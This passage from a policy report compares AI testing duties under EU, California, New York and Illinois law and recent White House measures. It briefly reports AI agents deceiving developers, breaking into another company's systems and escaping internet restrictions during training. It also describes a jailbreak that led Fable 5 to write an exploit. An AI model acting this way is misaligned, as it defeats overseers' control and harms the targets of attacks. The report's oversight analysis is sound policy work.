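Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, describes the launch as cancelled, while Rai calls it shelved, which leaves more room for a later release. Mint expected OpenAI to say more around its developer conference the next day. Neither Rai nor Mint gives a new release date or reports whether OpenAI's staff could keep using the model. Withdrawing a launch does not prevent internal use, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had never been on sale.

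## Testing duties already in law: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and no US federal statute on testing could have stopped the release. However, the EU's AI Act has required developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main parts of an Illinois law follow a year later.

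These laws differ mostly in who decides what is too dangerous. Suppose M's developer has promised in its framework to withhold any model whose uplift in biology exceeds 30 percentage points, and M's uplift is 20. If the law only requires the developer to follow its own framework, the developer can release M, and it could lawfully have set the limit at 50. If the law requires the developer to meet an outside standard, someone else can decide that 30 is too lenient. California, New York and Illinois chose the first kind of duty. The EU has part of the second, although its code of practice lets companies set the numbers.

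### The EU's duty to evaluate

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", roughly a danger that could spread widely across the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer can argue to the European Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can revise the criteria as the technology develops. The developer's revenue doesn't matter. M, at 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, is covered by these rules but would not be covered by any of the three state laws, which start at 10²⁶.

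Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also attack the model to look for weaknesses, document the results, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The duties began on 2 August 2025, according to EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55*, but developers of models already on the market got two more years to comply.

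The EU AI Act explicitly orders developers to run tests, which none of the state laws does. The phrase "state of the art" lets the standard rise as testing methods improve, but developers can't tell from the Act which tests would be enough.

The Act may also cover some internal use. A model that a developer builds into its own system normally does not count as being on the market if the developer uses it only for internal work and nobody's rights are affected. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. It is unclear how much internal use the Act therefore covers. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal to OpenAI, and an American company that runs a model only in the United States could argue that it has put nothing on the European market.

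### The EU code of practice

Independent experts drafted a code of practice to turn these broad duties into specific steps, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show it another way.

M's developer would begin by identifying risks. The code requires every signatory to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the developer gathers evidence, writes threat scenarios, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with criteria it set in advance, usually tiers of capability, and leaves a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.

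M's uplift of 20 points is below the limit of 30, but M would fail if the developer applied a margin of 15, because anything above 15 would then be too high. A margin of that size isn't excessive for a trial with 40 people in each group, since the 95% interval for M's uplift runs from about 2 to 38 points.

If the developer finds the risk acceptable, it can go on developing, using and selling M. If not, it must either add safeguards and assess M again, or restrict M, withdraw it or keep it off the market. The code applies this decision to development and internal use as well as release, which makes the code broader than most company frameworks were in December 2025.

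Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if the new model is similar to one it has already shown to be acceptably safe. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations can do rigorous outside testing, so developers could rely on the second exception quite often.

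After release, signatories give some outside researchers free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against researchers who follow the rules and publish what they find. That promise addresses the lost accounts and legal threats that uninvited testers have faced.

Around the time of release, the developer sends a detailed report on the model to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But it has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

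Critics have called the code both too strict and too weak. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. The obvious weakness is that each company still sets its own tiers, as it did under the Seoul commitments. But signatories must justify their tiers to an office that can question them, whereas after Seoul companies answered only to two nonprofits and the press.

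### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model either directly or through experts, and require access to the model and its source code for that evaluation. It can investigate if a company's answers were inadequate or if a panel of independent scientists has warned it about a systemic risk.

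If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU has some power to block a model, and no American state does. This power applies mainly after release, because developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch. That may be enough for a model that runs on a company's servers, since the company can switch it off. It would be nearly useless for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

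By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is little time to take a case from a request for documents to a fine, so it is too early to judge how willing it will be to use them. The 2026 amendments to the Act mainly delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, which are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

### California: SB 1047 and the law that replaced it

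In 2024, California nearly adopted a safety standard that developers would not have set themselves. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model, or using it internally, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of a disaster such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued over a model even if it complied with the developer's own protocol.

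Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill could give the public false confidence because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

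Newsom then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, described it as a blueprint for other states.

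The new law doesn't resolve the first objection in Newsom's veto message, because it still doesn't cover small but dangerous models, just as SB 1047 wouldn't have. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and limits the main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer of a frontier model has to publish little more than its contact details and the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Newsom accepted a lighter set of duties in 2025, with no ban on dangerous releases, no audits and no shutdown requirement.

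The official text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but never plainly orders the developer to run a test. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. An attorney general could argue that a framework with no tests fails to describe any of this, but one that promised a few weak tests would probably satisfy the law.

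SB 53 is stronger on disclosure. By the day it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety, but must explain the redactions where possible and keep the original for five years. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

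The law doesn't require a developer to let outsiders test anything. One of the ten subjects is the developer's use of third parties, but a developer that uses none could presumably say so.

The duty to act on results comes entirely from the company's own framework. For example, the successor to M needed five times the compute and so falls under SB 53. If the framework's limit is 15 points and the successor scores 20, releasing it would break the law, and the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. The law's penalty section does not provide for an order to withdraw the model.

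The developer could also raise the limit and release the model before explaining the change, because SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and a justification. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. It published the new policy and its reasons, which is all SB 53 requires of a company that changes its framework.

Making frameworks binding also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A company that promises to stop at 15 points takes on a legal risk that a company with a vague promise avoids. For example, it would be very hard for xAI to violate its statement that it "may utilize" certain procedures.

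### What California's incident rule would have caught

SB 53 covers models that only the developer's staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office keeps these summaries confidential. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

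The Hugging Face attack shows how narrow SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is. About 700 agents broke into another company's systems, yet OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" requires a threat to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The remaining possibility is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

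It is also unclear whether M's successor would pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The definition covers "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon and excludes information that is already public in a similar form. M's trial measured whether novices finished one laboratory step, so the result doesn't show whether the help was expert-level. The developer makes that judgement first, and the state may never see the evidence behind it.

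Supporters of California's law can still point to gains over the voluntary Seoul commitments. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups behind the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The legislature found that companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that some gave inconsistent or insufficient information. The law requires companies to publish frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and lets a state official sue companies that break their promises. Starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though any change would require action by the legislature.

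### New York: a ban that the governor removed

The original RAISE Act, passed by New York's legislature, was stronger than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which, according to the National Law Review, means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required annual independent audits.

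Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. The amendment removed the ban and the audit, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. It also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue-based one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

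The ban would have let the attorney general challenge a release that the developer's own framework allowed. It would have been hard to apply, because a court would have had to guess how many people might misuse the model to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. Developers would have had to make the same guess before a launch, and a cautious one might have delayed a fairly safe model. Even so, removing the ban left New York without its own standard for which models are too dangerous to release.

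The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 closely on frameworks, published results and reports on internal use. In a few places it is stricter:

- Developers must describe their procedures "in detail", which could make a vague framework easier to challenge.
- They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
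- A second or later violation can cost up to $3 million.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider requiring further reports.

The amendment did add one condition on releasing models. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's dangers. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day.

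IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Andrew Gounardes, the bill's state senate sponsor, defended the law as proof that innovation and safety need not conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and similar rules in two large states do make compliance simpler. But aligning the bill with California's law meant dropping the part that went furthest beyond it.

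### Illinois: an audit every year

In 2026 Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Its SB 315 otherwise has nearly the same definitions and requirements as California's and New York's laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that it is the only one of the three to require outside audits. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

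Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

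The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Such an audit could catch a developer that skipped a promised biology trial or ran it with half the planned participants. This is valuable because outsiders usually can't tell from a system card. But suppose M's developer ran the trial on M's successor exactly as promised, found 20 points of uplift, and released the model because the result was below its limit of 30. The auditor would have to report that the developer complied. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model or assess whether 30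 was a sensible limit.

Annual audits are also limited by their timing. The auditor will often be checking decisions about models that have been on sale for months, and Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026. An annual audit may improve the company's behaviour over time, but it won't delay a particular release.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) defends the change as a move from asking companies to document their risk management to making them show that it works. Auditors in other fields also mostly check whether a company follows its stated procedures. According to the Daily Herald, Governor JB Pritzker argued that Illinois had to act because Congress and the president would not. He hoped the states' laws would become a national framework, though Congress could still override them.

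In each state the attorney general enforces the main duties. New York's Department of Financial Services and Illinois's emergency management agency can also fine developers whose disclosure statements are missing or false. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation. The state fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of being caught in a false statement probably matter more to such a company than the state fines do.

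### Approved assessors in California, and the UK

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to supply trustworthy outside assessors. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", according to the version reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the state will set up a way to qualify and designate these organizations, which can assess a model's safety, risks and safeguards. The second law, AB 1405, covers the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

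Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, said that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But neither law requires developers to hire an assessor, so careless companies could avoid assessment even if careful ones volunteer and advertise the results.

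The laws could still help if others later require outside testing, because a qualification system gives new assessors a reason to form and a way to prove their competence. Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028, and some may well choose them from California's register. But an auditor qualified to check paperwork may not be able to run a good biology or cyber evaluation, so California will have to keep the two kinds of work separate.

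The UK has the opposite combination, a strong public tester and no frontier AI statute. UK AISI ran some of the most informative tests of Mythos and Astra, but with the developers' cooperation. British law does not entitle it to demand access to a model before release or to delay the release.

The four laws that impose duties on developers compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
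|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Developers with the main duties | Any, regardless of revenue | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Run tests | Yes, to the state of the art | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides |
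| Disclose results | Mainly to the AI Office | Public summaries; internal-use summaries to the state | Public summaries; internal-use summaries to the state | Public summaries; internal-use summaries to the state |
| Admit outsiders | Commission can evaluate; code expects independent evaluators, with exceptions | No duty; must describe any use of third parties | No duty; must describe any use of third parties | Annual compliance audit, with no duty to test the model |
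| Act on results | Must mitigate systemic risks; Commission can seek restriction or recall | Must follow own framework | Must follow own framework | Must follow own framework |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

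## The White House's voluntary review of models before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites, but does not require, developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted access to a model that Anthropic was already selling, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide. In September the heads of six companies promised Trump they would bring in outside auditors. None of these steps relied on a statute about testing AI.

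### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Federal testing of frontier models began before Trump's second term. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 the Safety Institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the institute's main work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI still tested models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two older agreements to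 fit the administration's priorities.

NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and that specialists from other agencies can join the tests. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the 2024 agreements. The number doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether any delayed a launch. CAISI's published work includes its joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

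CAISI's position is fairly weak for an organisation with this job. Congress has never given it permanent legal standing, and in spring 2026 the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up equity in the company to take the post.

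### Why the administration changed course

Trump had opposed new rules for AI, and the change came after Anthropic revealed in April how well Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, led work on a response and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The administration was worried about Mythos but was also trying to get it to more federal agencies so that they could look for weaknesses in their own networks.

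Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. By late May the review was voluntary, and Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives to the signing. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had reportedly raised objections with him in person.

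Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June, but the lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The signed order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before its release to selected partners, down from 90 in the draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also brings in the commerce secretary, whereas the draft went directly to the head of NIST. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) quotes Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, who called the change a minor win for the industry and thought Sacks had delayed the order but not defeated it.

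The shorter period probably mattered more to developers than "minor" suggests. Anthropic released three models within about three months that summer, and a 90-day wait for each would have been a serious burden. Thirty days is close to the EU code's 20 business days for outside evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer that offered only three days would still meet the order's terms.

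### What the order provides

Much of the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. Section 2 directs agencies to protect military and civilian systems and to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools. It also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches.

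Section 3 sets up the review. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is above the level that makes it a "covered frontier model". Unlike coverage under the state laws, this decision doesn't depend on training compute or revenue.

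Classified tests have an advantage over public ones because developers can't train on the questions. OpenAI had to discount Astra's perfect score on a public set of browser flaws for this reason. But a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will meet the threshold, and outsiders can't judge whether the threshold makes sense. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

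The process also measures only cyber capabilities. The invented model M would not be covered for its 20-point uplift in biology, or even for an uplift of 80 points. A tendency to ignore instructions would not make a model covered either. CAISI can test for biological dangers under its own agreements, but the order doesn't mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

Section 3 then directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

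The text ties the 30 days to release to the partners, although Business Standard describes them as coming before public release, which would normally happen later. A review tied to public release would never have started for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations.

If the agencies use those 30 days to test a model and find that it can break into well-defended networks, nothing in the order requires the developer to wait, add safeguards or tell anybody. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 leaves intact whatever powers agencies have under other laws.

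Several law firms doubted that the review would stay voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it "voluntary in form". *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), an analysis on the legal website Mondaq, argued that developers that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should leave room for the 30 days.

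Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the choice of partners could let the government punish companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Early access to a model like Mythos is valuable, so even an informal say in who gets it gives officials some power over the developer and its customers.

### A framework the public hasn't seen

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August the White House was inviting companies to review the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). It had finished the document by 4 August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Companies therefore seem to have had very little time to comment on the final version, though they may have seen earlier ones. Anthropic says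 that by the end of June it had worked with the government on the approach for about ten weeks.

In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) noted that many details of the process remained confidential. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

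The order requires the test itself to be kept secret, with good reason. It doesn't require secrecy about which companies take part, how long reviews last or how agencies respond to a bad result, and publishing those facts would hardly help an attacker. The five companies with CAISI agreements have accepted some government testing before release, but those agreements don't show which of them joined the August framework. Without the framework's text and a list of participants, the public can't tell whether a company has refused.

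### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of defenders. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

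Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and saw no other way to comply, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had not directly ordered a worldwide shutdown. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

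The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's engineers gave the report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, according to the Miami Herald (2026), and the models went offline within hours.

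Anthropic then tried the same problems on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the technique gave an attacker almost nothing that other products didn't already offer.

The company that ran this comparison also had the most to gain from it, so it would be better to have the government's evidence too. Officials may also have feared that a narrow way around the safeguards would lead to a wider one. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, so any way around them was more worrying than it would have been in a weaker model. But that fear needs testing, and the letter didn't cite any tests.

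### A doubtful use of export law

The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. One rule the letter cited covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter applied to foreigners in general, so civilians in countries such as Canada would also have lost access. The department also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

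The larger difficulty is whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But this requires a "release" of the technology itself. Someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

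The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained about this practice, called distillation. The essay responds by comparing models with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the compiled program that a computer runs, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country still does not cover compiled programs. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

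### How the suspension ended

The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company admits the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

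According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they said this of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the department had to cut off every foreign user. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick publicly explained that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

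The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government broader early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for their research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. These commitments go beyond what any developer was asked to do under the June order. Anthropic says that some of them continued earlier work, so it is unclear how much the company conceded to have the requirement dropped.

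The case shows that the US government can take a model off the market without a testing statute, at least for a few weeks. But export law restricts access by nationality, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access. The department had also set no standard in advance, so Anthropic couldn't have known how strong its safeguards had to be.

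Testing before release didn't prevent the dispute either. Anthropic says that it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. It warned at launch that people would find narrower ones. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. That is probably right if, as the company says, every safeguard in the industry has such gaps.

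A law could set a more sensible standard. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two criteria.

The order's speed counts in its favour. If Amazon had found a reliable way to unlock all of Mythos 5's abilities, a shutdown within hours might have prevented serious attacks, while a formal hearing could have taken weeks. A statute could keep such an emergency power but require officials to give their evidence and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. Even in its statement objecting to the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

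### The case for and against voluntary review

Voluntary review can start quickly. The administration issued an order and finished a framework within about four months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, while Congress had passed nothing. The agencies can also revise a classified test whenever models become too capable for it, without new legislation.

Voluntary review also gives both sides reasons to share secrets. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that CAISI's national security expertise complements the company's own testing. Companies can provide models without safeguards and lend engineers who know them well. A law could require companies to give access to a model, but it would be harder to make their engineers helpful. If companies expected officials to use every bad result against them, they might well respond through lawyers instead.

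However, a developer can refuse the review, and a careless one has the most reason to do so. A developer that takes part can still ignore the result and release the model. While the framework stays secret, customers cannot know whether a developer has refused the review or ignored its result.

Uneven treatment became a more serious objection after June. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That doesn't prove the Commerce Department had the same motive in June. But its letter gave no reasons, which left the suspicion in place, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic said it could do everything in Amazon's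 report.

Mandatory review wouldn't necessarily be fairer. The same agencies would probably run it and keep many of the same details secret, and an administration could still be harder on a company it disliked. But a company could ask a judge whether officials had properly applied the standard in the law, whereas Anthropic had no such standard to cite in June.

### The September accord

The administration then left more of the checking to the companies. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign it.

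Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would each check that these controls work, and a board committee would receive the reports and make sure any problems were fixed. The accord covers biological and chemical threats, which the June order left out. It also covers training, during which one of OpenAI's agents had got past its internet restrictions nine days earlier.

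The outside auditors would assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls that worked as planned could pass. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Its four promises also don't include publishing the auditor's findings, which Illinois will require at least in redacted form.

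The accord had no timetable for two months. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

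On this timetable, companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could usefully help write the standards, but they would then be judging controls they had helped design. Six large companies will also compete for the few qualified evaluators in the same few weeks.

The accord says only that making any of this law "may make sense" as the technology develops. On 4 October, Trump also announced a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That would put the deadline around the beginning of February 2027.

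## The case safety organisations make for compulsory testing

Under the September accord, each company hires its own auditor, and no law requires it to continue. Several advocacy groups want Congress to make such commitments mandatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would place government examiners inside every large developer. The think tank Third Way would prohibit the release of a frontier model until it passed a review, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants independent auditors to check every frontier company. A fourth group, Irreplaceable, wants frontier development to stop.

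### Government examiners for large developers

ARI launched in March 2024, arguing that Washington could adapt rules it already had for finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024). On 11 May 2026, while the White House was drafting its order on reviewing models, ARI (2026) wrote to President Trump to support the idea and to ask that reviewers test for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats as well as cyber threats. It also wanted federal contracts to depend on a model getting "a greenlight for release". The order Trump signed three weeks later covered only cyber capabilities and required nothing of developers.

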